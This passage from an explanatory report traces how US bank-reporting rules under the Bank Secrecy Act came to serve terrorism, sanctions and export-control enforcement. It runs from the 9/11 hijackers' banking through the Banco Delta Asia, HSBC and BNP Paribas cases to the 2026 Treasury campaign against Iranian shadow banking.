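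Laundering involves large sums, so banks looking for it can safely ignore many small transactions. Terrorists can often manage with small sums. The Commission's staff put the cost of the 1998 bombings of two American embassies in East Africa at about $10,000, and the cost of the September 11 attacks at $400,000 to $500,000. The money may come from legal sources, such as a salary or a charitable donation. Its purpose makes it criminal, and that purpose does not appear on a bank statement. AUSTRAC (2026), Australia's financial intelligence agency, still describes terrorism financing within the country as small in scale and usually involving small amounts.

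### What the hijackers' banks could see

The hijackers deposited about $300,000 in American bank accounts over nearly two years. Helpers in the United Arab Emirates and Germany wired about $130,000 of it. The hijackers carried in much of the rest as cash and traveler's checks, and some also used bank cards to draw on accounts abroad. Most of the wired money came in six transfers from Ali Abdul Aziz Ali, who worked for a computer wholesaler in Dubai. The 9/11 Commission's *The Financing of the 9/11 Plot*, an appendix to the monograph, lists these transfers.

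| Date in 2000 | Amount | Where the money went |
|---|---|---|
| April 16 | $5,000 | Account of a San Diego acquaintance of two hijackers, at Union Bank of California |
| June 29 | $5,000 | Western Union office in New York |
| July 18 | $10,000 | Joint account of Mohamed Atta and Marwan al Shehhi, at SunTrust Bank in Florida |
| August 5 | $9,500 | Same SunTrust account |
| August 29 | $20,000 | Same SunTrust account |
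| September 17 | $70,000 | Same SunTrust account |

Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who led the plot, worried that the size of the last transfer would alert the security services. Ali correctly thought it would not, because Dubai computer companies often sent such sums.

SunTrust's staff could see that two foreign students, whose flight school also banked at SunTrust, were receiving money from abroad and spending it in small amounts. The wires involved no cash at SunTrust, so they required no currency transaction reports. Activity that is out of character for an account is one ground for a suspicious activity report, but the Commission's staff thought the $70,000 was not out of character, since large deposits followed by small withdrawals are normal for foreign students. No financial institution filed a suspicious activity report on any of the 19 hijackers before the attacks, and the staff concluded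 that even with hindsight none should have. If a more cautious bank had filed one, officials would have learned only that two student pilots had received money from Dubai.

SunTrust came closest to becoming suspicious in June 2001, when Shehhi tried to cash a check for $2,180. His identity documents gave different addresses, and the signature did not seem to match the one on file. The branch manager refused the check and warned other branches of possible fraud. These were routine precautions against losses, and the check was below the $5,000 minimum for a suspicious activity report.

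The hijackers' cash left few traces in the reporting system either. Two of them opened an account in San Diego with $9,900, and two others opened one in Florida with $9,000. Both deposits were just under the $10,000 reporting threshold, whether by design or by chance. Zacarias Moussaoui, an associate of the plotters who was not among the 19, declared $35,000 to Customs when he landed in February 2001 and put $32,000 into an Oklahoma bank three days later. The Bank Secrecy Act requires travelers to declare more than $10,000, so the government had a record of his money. But bringing declared money into the country is legal, and the declaration gave nobody a reason to investigate him.

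Most of Title III's new duties on banks would probably have made little difference to the hijackers. They used passports and their own names, so they would have passed the identity checks that Section 326 later required, and they didn't need shell banks. Stricter checks on foreign institutions might have affected Ali. He sent his first wire through a Dubai exchange house that copied his work identity card, then switched to another that asked for no identification. But if the second had asked, it would have learned only his name, which gave no bank a reason to suspect him.

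### Charities and profiles

Terrorist groups also raise money, and the sums can be large. The Benevolence International Foundation, an Illinois charity that the American government designated a supporter of terrorism in 2002, took in more than $15 million between 1995 and 2000. The staff regarded it as an open question whether the charity had funded al Qaeda. Another Illinois charity on the government's list, the Global Relief Foundation, sent $3.7 million overseas in 2000 and did much of its work in places such as Chechnya and Afghanistan. Honest charities send money to the same places. If someone diverts part of a charity's money to fighters, this usually happens abroad, after the American bank has sent it.

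The FBI drew up a profile of the 9/11 hijackers to show banks what to look for. The hijackers had come to banks in groups, called themselves students, spent heavily on flight schools and first-class airfares, and received wire transfers from the United Arab Emirates. This profile might have caught another plot just like theirs. The New York Clearinghouse, a consortium of large banks, worked with government investigators for two years on a general profile of terrorist operatives and concluded that creating one was not possible.

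In January 2002 FinCEN published five patterns from real suspicious activity reports that might indicate terrorist fund-raising. The Commission's staff found that they were ordinary signs of money laundering involving "nationals of countries associated with terrorist activity". FinCEN had warned banks not to treat nationality as evidence by itself, but the staff worried that banks with no workable test would judge customers by religion or ethnicity. That would be unfair to customers and would overwhelm investigators with useless reports. The staff acknowledged that scrutiny by banks deters some open fund-raising by making it riskier, though nobody can measure how much.

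### Searching for a known name

By August 2001 the government had reason to believe that two al Qaeda operatives, Khalid al Mihdhar and Nawaf al Hazmi, were in the United States. Both had accounts in their own names at small New Jersey banks and used them until September 10. They paid for hotel rooms with debit cards, so the FBI could have located them with a quick look at the records. On August 27 Hazmi used his card to buy tickets for himself and his brother on American Airlines Flight 77, which the hijackers flew into the Pentagon. Two more of the five hijackers on that flight had opened accounts at the same time as Hazmi and given the same address. The FBI could therefore have used the records to get from two names to the whole team.

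The FBI would have needed to know which of thousands of banks to ask, and then wait while the bank answered a subpoena on paper. Section 314 of Title III removed the first obstacle by letting officials send suspects' names to banks. Today FinCEN posts the names on a secure website every two weeks, and banks have two weeks to check them against the past year's accounts and the past six months' other transactions. A match is only a lead, and investigators still need a subpoena or other legal process to get the documents (FinCEN 2025). One agent told the Commission's staff about a terrorism case in which conventional methods had found two accounts and a Section 314 search found 19 more.

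These searches work even if no bank has found the customer suspicious. They need accurate names and quick access to records, which many banks lacked at first. An official of one midsize bank said he had to email 28 people to answer one request. Because the searches depend on accurate names, identity checks under Section 326 were more useful for finding known suspects than for spotting unknown ones.

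Most searches under Section 314 do not concern terrorism. FinCEN (2013) counted 404 terrorism cases among its first 1,854 requests, or 22 percent. By June 23, 2026 the total had reached 9,091, of which 940 concerned terrorism (ABA Banking Journal, *Terrorism and money laundering aggregates published*, 2026). Between the two counts, terrorism accounted for about 7 percent of new requests. In fiscal year 2025 it accounted for 58 of 1,065, or 5 percent (FinCEN, *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025*, 2026). The other requests concerned money laundering, and FinCEN's early examples included cigarette smuggling, identity theft and investment fraud. Congress allowed both uses from the start.

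In 2025 banks found 64,259 matches for 6,883 names, but FinCEN did not say how many concerned terrorism. Its best evidence on outcomes is from 2013, when it reported that agencies using its feedback form, the newest at the time, said 74 percent of requests had contributed to arrests or indictments. But FinCEN had feedback on only 47 percent of requests, and agencies may have been more likely to reply when their cases succeeded. The 2013 figures also did not separate terrorism from money laundering.

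### How many reports concern terrorism

Financial institutions filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal year 2025. The web edition of FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2025* groups them into categories that include money laundering (2 million), fraud (1.8 million), structuring (1.25 million) and gaming (53,000), but it has no separate category for terrorism.

Partial counts suggest that only a tiny share of bank reports concern terrorism. After Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023, FinCEN asked banks to watch for the group's financing and to mark their reports with a key term. According to FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2024*, banks filed about 320 such reports that fiscal year, and about 30 more under an advisory on Iran-backed terrorist groups. Institutions filed 4.7 million reports in total that year. Banks can report terrorism without using these key terms, so the true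 number is higher, but even a hundred times as many would be less than 1 percent of the total.

Terrorism is rare and one good report could matter a great deal, so the reports could be useful even if only a small share relate to it. A better comparison is how often they turn up in investigations. In fiscal year 2025, 15.1 percent of the FBI's active international terrorism investigations were linked to suspicious activity reports or currency transaction reports, compared with 47.6 percent for its organized crime and drug program. The year before, the figures were 16.2 and 40 percent. This is roughly what we would expect if reports designed for drug money are less suited to terrorism. However, a link means only that a subject of the investigation appears in the reports, not that the reports helped.

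The label "terrorism" has also become less reliable. A 2025 executive order provided for listing drug cartels as foreign terrorist organizations, and FinCEN's latest table adds "Foreign Terrorist Organization" to the name of the FBI's program on transnational organized crime. Future figures on terrorism may therefore include more drug money, which the reporting system was built to catch. The figures could then improve even if the reports were no better at finding people like the hijackers.

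Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), has found that investigators use bank reports widely, but it has not established how many terrorism cases the reports help to solve. In its survey of six federal law enforcement agencies, published in *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020), more than 72 percent of personnel said they had used Bank Secrecy Act reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018. The figure covers drugs, fraud and other crimes as well as terrorism. In 2022 GAO found that agencies usually do not track how useful the reports are. In *Anti-Money Laundering* (2024), it reported that only 2 to 10 percent of those asked had answered FinCEN's satisfaction surveys, and that the government had no comprehensive data on the outcomes of its investigations into illicit finance.

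### The SWIFT program

Meanwhile, the Treasury had found a way to get payment records without using the Bank Secrecy Act. Banks in different countries send each other payment instructions through SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative owned by its member banks. SWIFT does not move the money, but its messages identify the sender, the recipient, their banks and the amount. Soon after September 11, the Treasury began to subpoena these messages in bulk from SWIFT's data center in the United States. The Treasury relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the law behind most American sanctions, which gives the president wide powers over foreign transactions after declaring a national emergency. Officials argued that the Right to Financial Privacy Act did not apply, because SWIFT was a messaging service and not a bank.

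The New York Times and other newspapers disclosed the program in 2006. The Treasury replied that it searched the messages only for people it already had reason to connect with terrorism. European privacy regulators objected that SWIFT had broken European law, and SWIFT rearranged its systems so that messages within Europe no longer passed through the American center. To go on receiving them, the Treasury needed Europe's consent. The European Parliament rejected a first agreement in 2010 and approved a second one later that year, with stricter use limits:

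- The Treasury may use the data only to prevent, investigate, detect or prosecute terrorism and its financing.
- Each search must start from existing information that gives reason to link the person to terrorism, and data mining is forbidden.
- Europol, the EU's police agency, checks the Treasury's requests before SWIFT hands over any data.
- The Treasury must delete messages that no search has extracted after a fixed period.
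- Independent overseers monitor the searches and can block them.

These limits are tighter than anything in the Bank Secrecy Act, which lets police use reports for any crime. The Europeans could insist on them because they controlled data that the Treasury wanted. But SWIFT still hands over messages in bulk, most of them about people nobody suspects, and because the searches are secret, it is hard for outsiders to judge the results.

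### Detecting strangers and tracing suspects

In 2003, soon after Congress extended the reporting system, the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar argued that money laundering enforcement fell mainly on drug offenders and others close to the underlying crime, and did much less to disrupt criminal finance in general. A year later the economists Peter Reuter and Edwin Truman found little sign that the controls had reduced the crimes that produced the money. Terrorism was an even harder target because it takes so little money.

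Defenders say financial tracking helps once investigators have a name. In testimony to the Senate Banking Committee (2004), the 9/11 Commission's representatives called following the money "a particularly powerful tool" for identifying operatives and sympathizers. The founder of the FBI's terrorist financing section told the Commission's staff that under the new procedures the bureau would find Mihdhar "in a heartbeat". The staff wrote that rapid financial tracking had located operatives in a foreign country and prevented attacks there on several occasions. They gave no details, so the claim rests largely on the word of officials.

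Both sides can be right, because the skeptics mostly doubt that banks can detect terrorists, while the defenders praise bank records as a way to trace them. Banks hold those records whether or not they have filed a report, and investigators get them by searching for a name and then using a subpoena. The usefulness of the records therefore supports requiring banks to identify their customers and keep records for several years, but it is only weak evidence that the reports help or that banks can recognize terrorists from their transactions.

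Some people wanted to close the gap by giving bank employees security clearances and secret intelligence about suspects. The Commission's staff opposed this because much of the intelligence was unproven and banks might close innocent people's accounts. One financial institution had told them that New York City alone had 85 men named Mohamed Atta. The staff instead recommended accurate customer records, fast electronic searches and good contacts between banks and the FBI, which would need a subpoena to learn more than whether an account existed. They did not ask banks to file more suspicious activity reports, but filings by banks and other financial firms have kept rising, from 4.3 million in fiscal year 2022 to 4.8 million in 2025.

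## How did sanctions and export controls come to rely on bank reports?

Congress amended the Bank Secrecy Act to cover terrorism. Extending bank reporting to sanctions and export controls took much less new wording, because officials found they could use their existing powers for both. By 2026 the Treasury was using banks' reports to trace how Iran sells its oil and buys technology.

### Bans, reports and licenses

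Sanctions are legal bans on dealing with listed people, firms or countries. In the United States, the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) administers them, mostly under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, and for Cuba under the older Trading with the Enemy Act. When OFAC lists a company, American banks must immediately freeze any of its property they hold and report it to OFAC. A bank that moves the company's money breaks the law even if it reports the payment in full.

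Under the BSA, by contrast, a bank that finds a payment suspicious can often carry it out and report it afterward. Banks long had little role in export controls, the licensing rules on sending sensitive goods and technology abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces these rules mainly against exporters, who know what they are shipping, while a bank sees only the payment.

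Suppose the garden furniture firm wires its $40,000 to a trading company in Dubai. If OFAC has listed that company, the bank's software should recognize the name, and the bank must stop the payment. But a listed Iranian oil trader can set up a company under a new name that the software will not recognize. A bank employee might still wonder why a furniture seller is paying a four-month-old company with no website, and file a suspicious activity report. Sanctions officials can use such reports to decide which names to add to the list.

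The Treasury was well placed to make this connection because the same under secretary has overseen both OFAC and FinCEN since 2004. Stuart Levey, the first to hold the post, led the case that showed what a money laundering power could do in foreign policy.

### A small bank in Macau

Banco Delta Asia was the fourth smallest commercial bank in Macau, a Chinese territory. It had about 340 employees and $35 million in equity. On September 15, 2005, the Treasury announced that the bank was "of primary money laundering concern" under Section 311 of Title III, and proposed to bar American banks from holding correspondent accounts for it.

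FinCEN's *Finding That Banco Delta Asia SARL Is a Financial Institution of Primary Money Laundering Concern* (2005) was based on allegations of ordinary financial crimes. FinCEN wrote that the bank had served North Korean agencies and front companies for more than 20 years. It alleged that senior bank officials had agreed to put counterfeit dollars into circulation, and that the bank had run a multimillion-dollar account for a known drug trafficker. The finding does not mention nuclear weapons. FinCEN attributed much of the evidence to unnamed "sources", and a 2003 law lets the Treasury show classified evidence to a judge without showing it to the bank.

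The officials who planned the action had wider aims. David Asher, who coordinated the State Department's working group on North Korea until 2005, listed three objectives for the campaign that included this case in *Prepared Testimony by David Asher Before a House Foreign Affairs Joint Subcommittee* (2007): enforcing the law for its own sake, cutting off the regime's illicit income, and containing weapons proliferation by keeping arms-trading companies out of the international financial system. He testified that the planners had expected banks around the world to drop North Korea. Section 311 permits this mixture of motives, because it requires the Treasury to consider national security and foreign policy, as well as the effect on banks, when choosing a special measure.

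Depositors responded by withdrawing more than $130 million in a single trading day, according to the South China Morning Post's *The man who forced Pyongyang back to the table*. That was nearly four times the bank's equity. Macau's authorities took over the bank and froze 52 accounts linked to North Korea, which held about $25 million. In December 2005, FinCEN's *Guidance to Financial Institutions on the Provision of Banking Services* warned American banks that North Korea might look for accounts elsewhere. It also encouraged banks worldwide to take precautions, and Levey visited several countries to urge the same. By April 2006, at least two dozen financial institutions had restricted or ended their dealings with North Korea, according to NCNK's *North Korea and Banco Delta Asia*, a chronology by an American group that favors engagement with the country.

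The Treasury did not issue a binding rule until March 2007, eighteen months after the announcement. In *Prepared Remarks of Stuart Levey Under Secretary for Terrorism and Financial Intelligence*, Levey said banks elsewhere had made "independent determinations" that North Korean business was too risky. Legally, the decisions were independent, since nobody had ordered the banks to stop. But a foreign bank that kept its North Korean customers risked the same treatment as Banco Delta Asia, and Asher told Congress he hoped fear of this had made the Chinese authorities act more broadly.

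Lawful trade used the same channels. A banker with North Korean customers wrote in the Nautilus Institute's *US Financial Allegations* that most of those customers imported food, raw materials and consumer goods, and that his bank could not hold accounts for state-owned companies. About $7 million of the frozen money belonged to foreign account holders at Daedong Credit Bank.

North Korea walked out of the six-party talks, its negotiations with the United States, China, Japan, Russia and South Korea over its nuclear weapons. American officials at first insisted that the bank case was only about protecting the dollar from counterfeiters. They later negotiated over the case, and both sides understood that resolving it was part of the February 2007 nuclear agreement. When the State Department wanted the $25 million returned, no commercial bank dared to take it from Banco Delta Asia. In June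 the Treasury promised there would be no penalties, and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York accepted the money, which then passed through Russia's central bank and a Russian commercial bank to North Korea.

Critics with opposite views of North Korea objected to how the government had combined policing with diplomacy. McGlynn argued in *Financial Sanctions and North Korea* that Washington was running a sanctions campaign and calling it law enforcement. Klingner (2007) argued in *Banking Transfer Plays to North Korean Demands*, written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, that linking the bank to the nuclear talks had needlessly undermined American diplomacy. The State Department's supporters could reply that North Korea invited nuclear inspectors while the money was in transit.

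The bank sued in 2013. In September 2019 FinCEN rejected its petition to lift the rule because it judged the bank's controls still inadequate. Less than a year later FinCEN settled the lawsuit and agreed to reassess the bank, according to its *Withdrawal of the Notice of Finding Involving Banco Delta Asia SARL (BDA)* (2020). The case ended without a court deciding whether the finding had been justified.

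Other Section 311 cases fit the law's stated purpose more easily. *Treasury Designates Banco Delta Asia as Primary Money Laundering Concern* lists the earlier targets, including Ukraine, Nauru, Burma and banks in Latvia, Belarus and Syria. The U.S. Treasury lifted its finding on Ukraine after Ukrainian authorities dealt with the weaknesses it had identified.

### Payment messages with the names removed

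OFAC's lists work only if American banks can see who is paying whom. For years several large European banks hid this information through a practice called wire stripping. Suppose a Sudanese company under sanctions owes a supplier $1 million, and its European bank sends the payment through New York. The payment message should name the company, and the New York bank's software would stop it. But if an employee in Europe deletes the name or replaces it with the European bank's own, the New York bank sees only one bank paying another and lets the money through.

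The New York bank then breaks the sanctions without knowing it. Its anti-money-laundering checks fail too, because its staff cannot judge whether a payment is normal for a customer whose name is missing. Wire stripping therefore gave prosecutors a reason to treat sanctions and money laundering together. Lloyds, Credit Suisse, Barclays and ING had settled such sanctions cases before the two best-known ones.

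In December 2012 HSBC, a British bank, accepted charges under both the BSA and sanctions laws, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *HSBC Holdings Plc. and HSBC Bank USA N.A. Admit to Anti-Money Laundering*. The BSA charges were that its American subsidiary had failed to run an effective anti-money-laundering program or to check its foreign correspondent account holders properly. Prosecutors said these failures helped criminals launder at least $881 million in drug proceeds, Courthouse News reported. On sanctions, HSBC admitted falsifying the records of New York banks while it moved hundreds of millions of dollars for clients in Iran, Myanmar, Sudan, Libya and elsewhere, according to the Manhattan District Attorney's *District Attorney Vance Announces $375 Million Settlement with HSBC Bank* (2012).

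Prosecutors agreed to suspend the charges for five years while an outside monitor watched the bank. HSBC forfeited $1.256 billion to the Justice Department and paid $665 million in civil penalties, $500 million to the Comptroller of the Currency and $165 million to the Federal Reserve, according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *HSBC to Pay $1.9 Billion, Gets Monitor and Prosecution Deferred*. The $375 million in the District Attorney's announcement appears to be part of the forfeiture, in which case sanctions accounted for less than a third of it.

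In 2014 BNP Paribas, the largest French bank, pleaded guilty to conspiring to violate the two sanctions laws, though federal prosecutors did not charge it under the BSA. It had processed billions of dollars for Sudanese, Iranian and Cuban entities between 2004 and 2012, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *BNP Paribas Pleads Guilty to Conspiring to Violate U.S. Economic Sanctions*. Firstpost's *BNP Paribas agrees to pay $9 bn after pleading guilty* reported that the bank had stripped information from wire transfers, and that it also pleaded guilty in a New York court to conspiracy and falsifying business records. Fox Business' *France's BNP Pleads Guilty, Agrees to $8.8B Fine* reported the Justice Department's claim that BNP was the first global bank to agree to plead guilty to large-scale, systematic sanctions violations.

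| | HSBC (2012) | BNP Paribas (2014) |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Charges suspended for five years, with a monitor | Guilty plea |
| Federal charges | BSA and sanctions laws | Sanctions laws only |
| Forfeiture | $1.256 billion | More than $8.8 billion |
| Fines and civil penalties | $665 million | $140 million |
| Total | About $1.9 billion | About $8.9 billion |

BNP Paribas paid more than four times as much as HSBC, although HSBC's case also included drug money. Prosecutors could bring the wire-stripping cases without relying on suspicious activity reports, so the cases are not evidence that the reports catch sanctions evaders. But the cases gave every bank with dollar business a strong reason to handle sanctions and money laundering together, using the same customer files.

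### From payments to goods

Other governments meanwhile widened the purpose of their controls. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries set up in 1989, sets the international standards on money laundering and publicly names countries whose controls are weak. Its first recommendations, in 1990, covered drug money. It extended them to other serious crimes in 1996, terrorist financing in October 2001 and the financing of weapons proliferation in 2008. Since 2012 its standards have required countries to enforce the United Nations' financial sanctions against proliferators. Banks must therefore look out for North Korean weapons buyers even in countries that have no dispute with North Korea, and they usually do so through the programs they first built to catch drug money.

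In 2001, Title III added certain export control violations to the US list of crimes that can underlie a money laundering charge, but banks gave them little attention for two decades. That changed after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, when the Commerce Department restricted exports to Russia and Russian buyers began ordering through companies in other countries. In June 2022, FinCEN and BIS sent banks a joint alert listing the goods that most worried BIS, trade documents to consider, and 22 warning signs of evasion.

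The alert also told banks how to label reports of suspected Russian evasion. A bank was to enter the key term "FIN-2022-RUSSIABIS" near the top of the form, tick the box for "Other Suspicious Activity", and write "Russia Export Restrictions Evasion" beside it. According to Steptoe's *New Joint Alert Puts Export Compliance Focus on Financial Institutions*, the bank was also to explain in its account of the facts how the activity related to the alert, and to give the product's industry code if it knew it. Investigators could then search millions of reports for the ones about Russian purchases. FinCEN had in effect created a new kind of report without changing the statute, the $5,000 threshold or the form.

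The legal basis was banks' existing duty to report suspicious transactions. Mondaq's *FinCEN/BIS Joint Alert Urges Vigilance On Export Sanction Evaders* summarizes that duty as covering any transaction designed to evade export controls. The 1996 test does not mention export controls, but payments for smuggled goods fit easily under its conditions on illegal money and on transactions with no apparent lawful purpose. The alert's reading is therefore reasonable, though it shows how broadly a rule based on suspicion can apply. Steptoe, a law firm, pointed out that a bank can have grounds to report a transaction that breaks no export rule.

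Another law firm's summary, Crowell & Moring's *FinCEN and the U.S. Department of Commerce Issue Joint Alert*, concluded that banks now had to understand the export restrictions themselves. A compliance officer trained to recognize cash from drug sales had to judge whether a payment for "electronic parts" was for household appliances or missile guidance systems, usually without seeing the goods.

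FinCEN and BIS issued a supplementary alert in May 2023. That November they added a second key term, "FIN-2023-GLOBALEXPORT", for evasion of American export controls unrelated to the war in Ukraine. In less than a year and a half, a measure that began as a response to the invasion had expanded to cover all American export controls, including those on advanced AI chips.

Banks responded to the request, and FinCEN used their reports in a study of Russian purchasing published on September 8, 2023 (JD Supra, 2023). The study examined payments that banks suspected were connected to export control breaches. It is good evidence that the alerts gave officials usable information, but only indirect evidence that they kept goods out of Russia, because a buyer who loses one supplier can look for another.

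### Iran and the uses of Section 311 in 2026

FinCEN has used Section 311 frequently since 2025, and some of the targets are close to what Congress had in mind in 2001. In May 2025 it proposed to cut off Huione Group, a Cambodian financial group that it accused of laundering the proceeds of online scams and North Korean cyber thefts. It imposed the ban in October 2025, and its director said Huione had laundered at least $4 billion, according to National Law Review (2026). After other companies took over some of Huione's business, FinCEN's *Definition of Huione Group* (2026) proposed extending the ban to one of them, H-Pay Service, and to any "successor entity". In November 2025 FinCEN proposed similar restrictions on ten Mexican gambling establishments that it linked to money laundering for the Sinaloa Cartel, according to Crowell & Moring's *Treasury Continues Focus On Cartels* (2025).

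Congress has also copied the special measures into laws aimed at particular threats. Cooley's *FinCEN's NPRM Signals an Expanded Use of Section 311* gives two examples, the FEND Off Fentanyl Act and a section of the Combating Russian Money Laundering Act.

The campaign against Iran has relied most on banks' reports. Iranian firms under sanctions use exchange houses and front companies abroad to receive and make payments, a system that American officials call shadow banking. Arnold & Porter's *FinCEN Issues Advisory On Iranian "Shadow Banking" Network* (2025) describes the warning signs that FinCEN gave banks in June 2025. One was a payment involving a general trading company that operates in a free trade zone in the United Arab Emirates and has obscure owners, accounts at several local banks, and trading partners mostly in Singapore and Hong Kong. If the garden furniture firm's new supplier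 in Dubai had these features, the bank would have a reason to report the firm's payment for chairs.

In October 2025 FinCEN estimated that potential Iranian shadow banking had moved about $9 billion through American correspondent accounts in 2024. On August 24, 2026 the Treasury launched Operation Economic Outcast, a campaign to cut Iran off from international trade and finance. Four days later FinCEN proposed a Section 311 ban on the five UAE branches of Banque Misr, an Egyptian state-owned bank. FinCEN estimated that the branches had processed $1.8 billion for 103 companies that might belong to Iranian networks. National Law Review's *FinCEN Proposes to Designate Banque Misr UAE as a Primary Money Laundering Concern* reports this figure alongside the $9 billion estimate.

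OFAC could have put the branches on its sanctions list instead, which would have frozen their American property at once. Mondaq's *Treasury Uses Financial Diplomacy To Increase Pressure On Iran* (2026) attributes the milder choice to Egypt and the UAE being American allies and Banque Misr being Egypt's second largest bank. Section 311 allowed the Treasury to threaten a ban, invite comments until October 1 and leave time for negotiation. National Law Review's *Operation Economic Outcast* (2026) advised banks that the proposal was not yet binding but that prudent institutions would not wait for the final rule. Banks had also acted before the final rule in the Macau case. The ban had still not taken effect in late November, according to L'Identità's *Assedio finanziario all'Iran* (2026), an Italian newspaper report.

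Export controls were part of the campaign too. Legal 500's *Treasury Conducting "Operation Economic Outcast" To Financially Isolate Iran* (2026) lists, as part of the operation, a September 8 FinCEN alert on Iran's attempts to buy American and other Western aircraft and parts. Two days later the bureau invited people anywhere in the world to report Iranian sanctions evasion, with rewards of 10 to 30 percent of any penalties it collected.

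On November 23, 2026, FinCEN published an analysis of 4,983 suspicious activity reports that banks had filed between January 2025 and August 2026. That was about one in every 1,600 such reports filed in the period, if banks kept filing at the 2025 rate. The reports described $14.7 billion in payments with possible links to Iranian shadow banking, according to Newsroom America's *Treasury's FinCEN Flags Nearly $15 Billion in Potential Iranian Shadow Banking* (2026). The largest flow, about $2.6 billion, went from banks in mainland China to banks in the UAE, and the companies involved worked in oil, shipping, investment and technology procurement.

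These are suspicions, and some may concern innocent firms. Gulf News' *Nearly $15 billion in possible Iranian 'shadow banking' flagged by US Treasury* (2026) reported that the Treasury had not confirmed that the money was Iranian. OFAC sanctioned more than two dozen exchange houses, alleged front companies and individuals on the day of the analysis, but the newspaper described this as a separate action. The timing alone does not prove that banks' reports supplied the names. According to Minfin's *$14,7 млрд через тіньові фінансові мережі* (2026), a report on a Ukrainian financial news site, FinCEN saw indications that the volume of such payments had fallen in 2026 and took this as a possible sign of disruption. A fall could also mean that the networks had learned to avoid the warning signs that FinCEN had published.

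### Weaponized interdependence and the official case

In 2019 the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman named this kind of power "weaponized interdependence" in the journal *International Security*. They argue that global networks tend to grow around a few hubs, as dollar payments grew around banks in New York. A government with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which they call the panopticon effect, or shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect. It can do so only if it has suitable laws and agencies at home. The BSA gives American officials both powers, since suspicious activity reports let them watch the hub and Section 311 lets them close it to a chosen bank.

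Officials say the same powers protect American banks, and anyone who relies on them, from foreign banks that launder money, and that the Treasury is entitled to keep such banks out. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called financial institutions "the first line of defense" when he presented the November figures. Much of the record supports this view. HSBC's lapses let drug traffickers launder hundreds of millions of dollars, and the Treasury dropped one of its first Section 311 cases after Ukraine improved its controls.

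Farrell and Newman's account can be right even if officials are sincere, and the two views conflict only over what decides when the Treasury starts and stops an action. If protection were the whole explanation, the Treasury would act when it found laundering and relent when the bank improved. Banco Delta Asia fits this only in part. The ban on the bank lasted until 2020, long after the nuclear talks had ended, and FinCEN was still criticizing its controls in 2019. But the North Korean money went back in 2007 because diplomats needed it to, only three months after the Treasury had confirmed its findings about the bank. If the explanation about allies is right, the choice of a proposed rule for Banque Misr also had little to do with money laundering. The evidence suggests that financial crime determines which banks the Treasury can act against, while foreign policy strongly influences which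 of them it chooses and how hard it presses.

The theory also implies that governments under pressure will look for ways around the hub, and Russia's A7 Network is an example. A fugitive Moldovan oligarch and a Russian state-owned bank created it to evade the sanctions that followed the 2022 invasion, according to the National Law Review's *Targeting Iran Finance, Treasury Sanctions Russia-Linked Sanctions Evasion A7 Network*. A customer gives the network the details of a debt to a foreign supplier, and the network settles with the customer in its own records. It then has a company outside Russia, called a sub-agent, pay the supplier, so the payment looks like normal trade. Users have included North Korea, Iran's central bank and ransomware gangs.

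On October 1, 2026, OFAC put the network on its sanctions list as a criminal organization, FinCEN proposed to ban transfers involving its sub-agents, and the bureau sent banks an alert on how to recognize and report them. The network had hidden its customers' names, but its sub-agents still made the final payments through correspondent banks and SWIFT.

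## What are bank reports used for in 2026?

Officials who traced Iranian oil money through banks' reports relied on a purpose clause that Congress had recently rewritten. The Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020, which became law on January 1, 2021, replaced the old clause with a longer one. By 2026 the executive branch was also using the reports against fraud in public programs, employers of unauthorized immigrants, and drug cartels that it had labeled terrorists. It had not asked Congress to change the clause again.

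### The new purpose clause

The old clause covered only reports and records that would be useful to investigators and, from 2001, to intelligence agencies. The U.S. Code's *Money and Finance* now lists five purposes:

- obtaining reports and records that are "highly useful" in investigations, risk assessments and intelligence work against terrorism;
- preventing money laundering and terrorist financing through financial institutions' own programs;
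- tracking money that comes from crime or that someone intends for crime or terrorism;
- assessing the risks of money laundering, terrorist finance, tax evasion and fraud, to protect the financial system and national security;
- sharing information among financial institutions, regulators and law enforcement agencies.

Congress also removed the word "international" from the clause on terrorism. Since 2001, intelligence agencies had been allowed to use the reports only to protect against "international terrorism". The new clause also covers an American group with no foreign ties that officials suspect of political violence. The police could already use bank reports in a criminal investigation of such a group, but intelligence analysts can now search them without a criminal investigation. As one safeguard, Title III requires screening for political and religious activity.

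The 2020 Act required the Attorney General to report every year on how often bank reports lead to subpoenas, arrests and convictions. In 2024, GAO found that the government still lacked comprehensive figures on this.

On June 30, 2021, FinCEN published national priorities for banks' anti-money-laundering programs, including fraud, terrorist financing, drug trafficking, transnational organized crime, and human trafficking and smuggling. Rules that FinCEN and other regulators proposed between April and July 2026 would require banks to include these priorities in their risk assessments, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). If the rules take effect, FinCEN could change what every bank focuses on by revising the list.

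### Who searches the reports

About 335,000 institutions and other filers sent FinCEN nearly 29 million reports in fiscal year 2025. Of these, 21.5 million were currency transaction reports, and most of the rest were suspicious activity reports or Americans' declarations of their foreign accounts.

FinCEN counted 464 federal, state and local agencies with access to bank report data, 32 more than the year before. In fiscal year 2024, more than 12,000 people had permission to use it. Agencies ran over 63.9 million searches in 2025, including 2.5 million through FinCEN's own search tool. Federal agencies that have connected the data to their own systems ran the other 61.4 million, and software probably runs many of these as a routine step. The Treasury required written requests for the data in the early 1970s, but that practice has mostly disappeared.

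The IRS still uses bank reports heavily, as Congress intended in 1970. Its criminal investigators checked 94 percent of their cases against the data in 2025 and ran more than 3.9 million searches, according to the IRS (2026). In almost 89 percent of the investigations they opened, the main subject appeared in at least one report. At the FBI, 38.8 percent of active investigations into complex financial crime and 27.4 percent of those into public corruption were linked to suspicious activity or currency transaction reports.

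These shares are high partly because the reports cover so many people. Anyone who runs a cash business will probably appear in a currency transaction report eventually, whether or not the business pays its taxes. The share of investigations that begin with a report is a better measure of what the reports contribute. In 2025, 11.7 percent of the IRS's criminal investigations began with a report, and nine in ten of those began with a suspicious activity report. Currency transaction reports are more than four times as numerous, but only about 1 percent of all IRS criminal investigations began with one.

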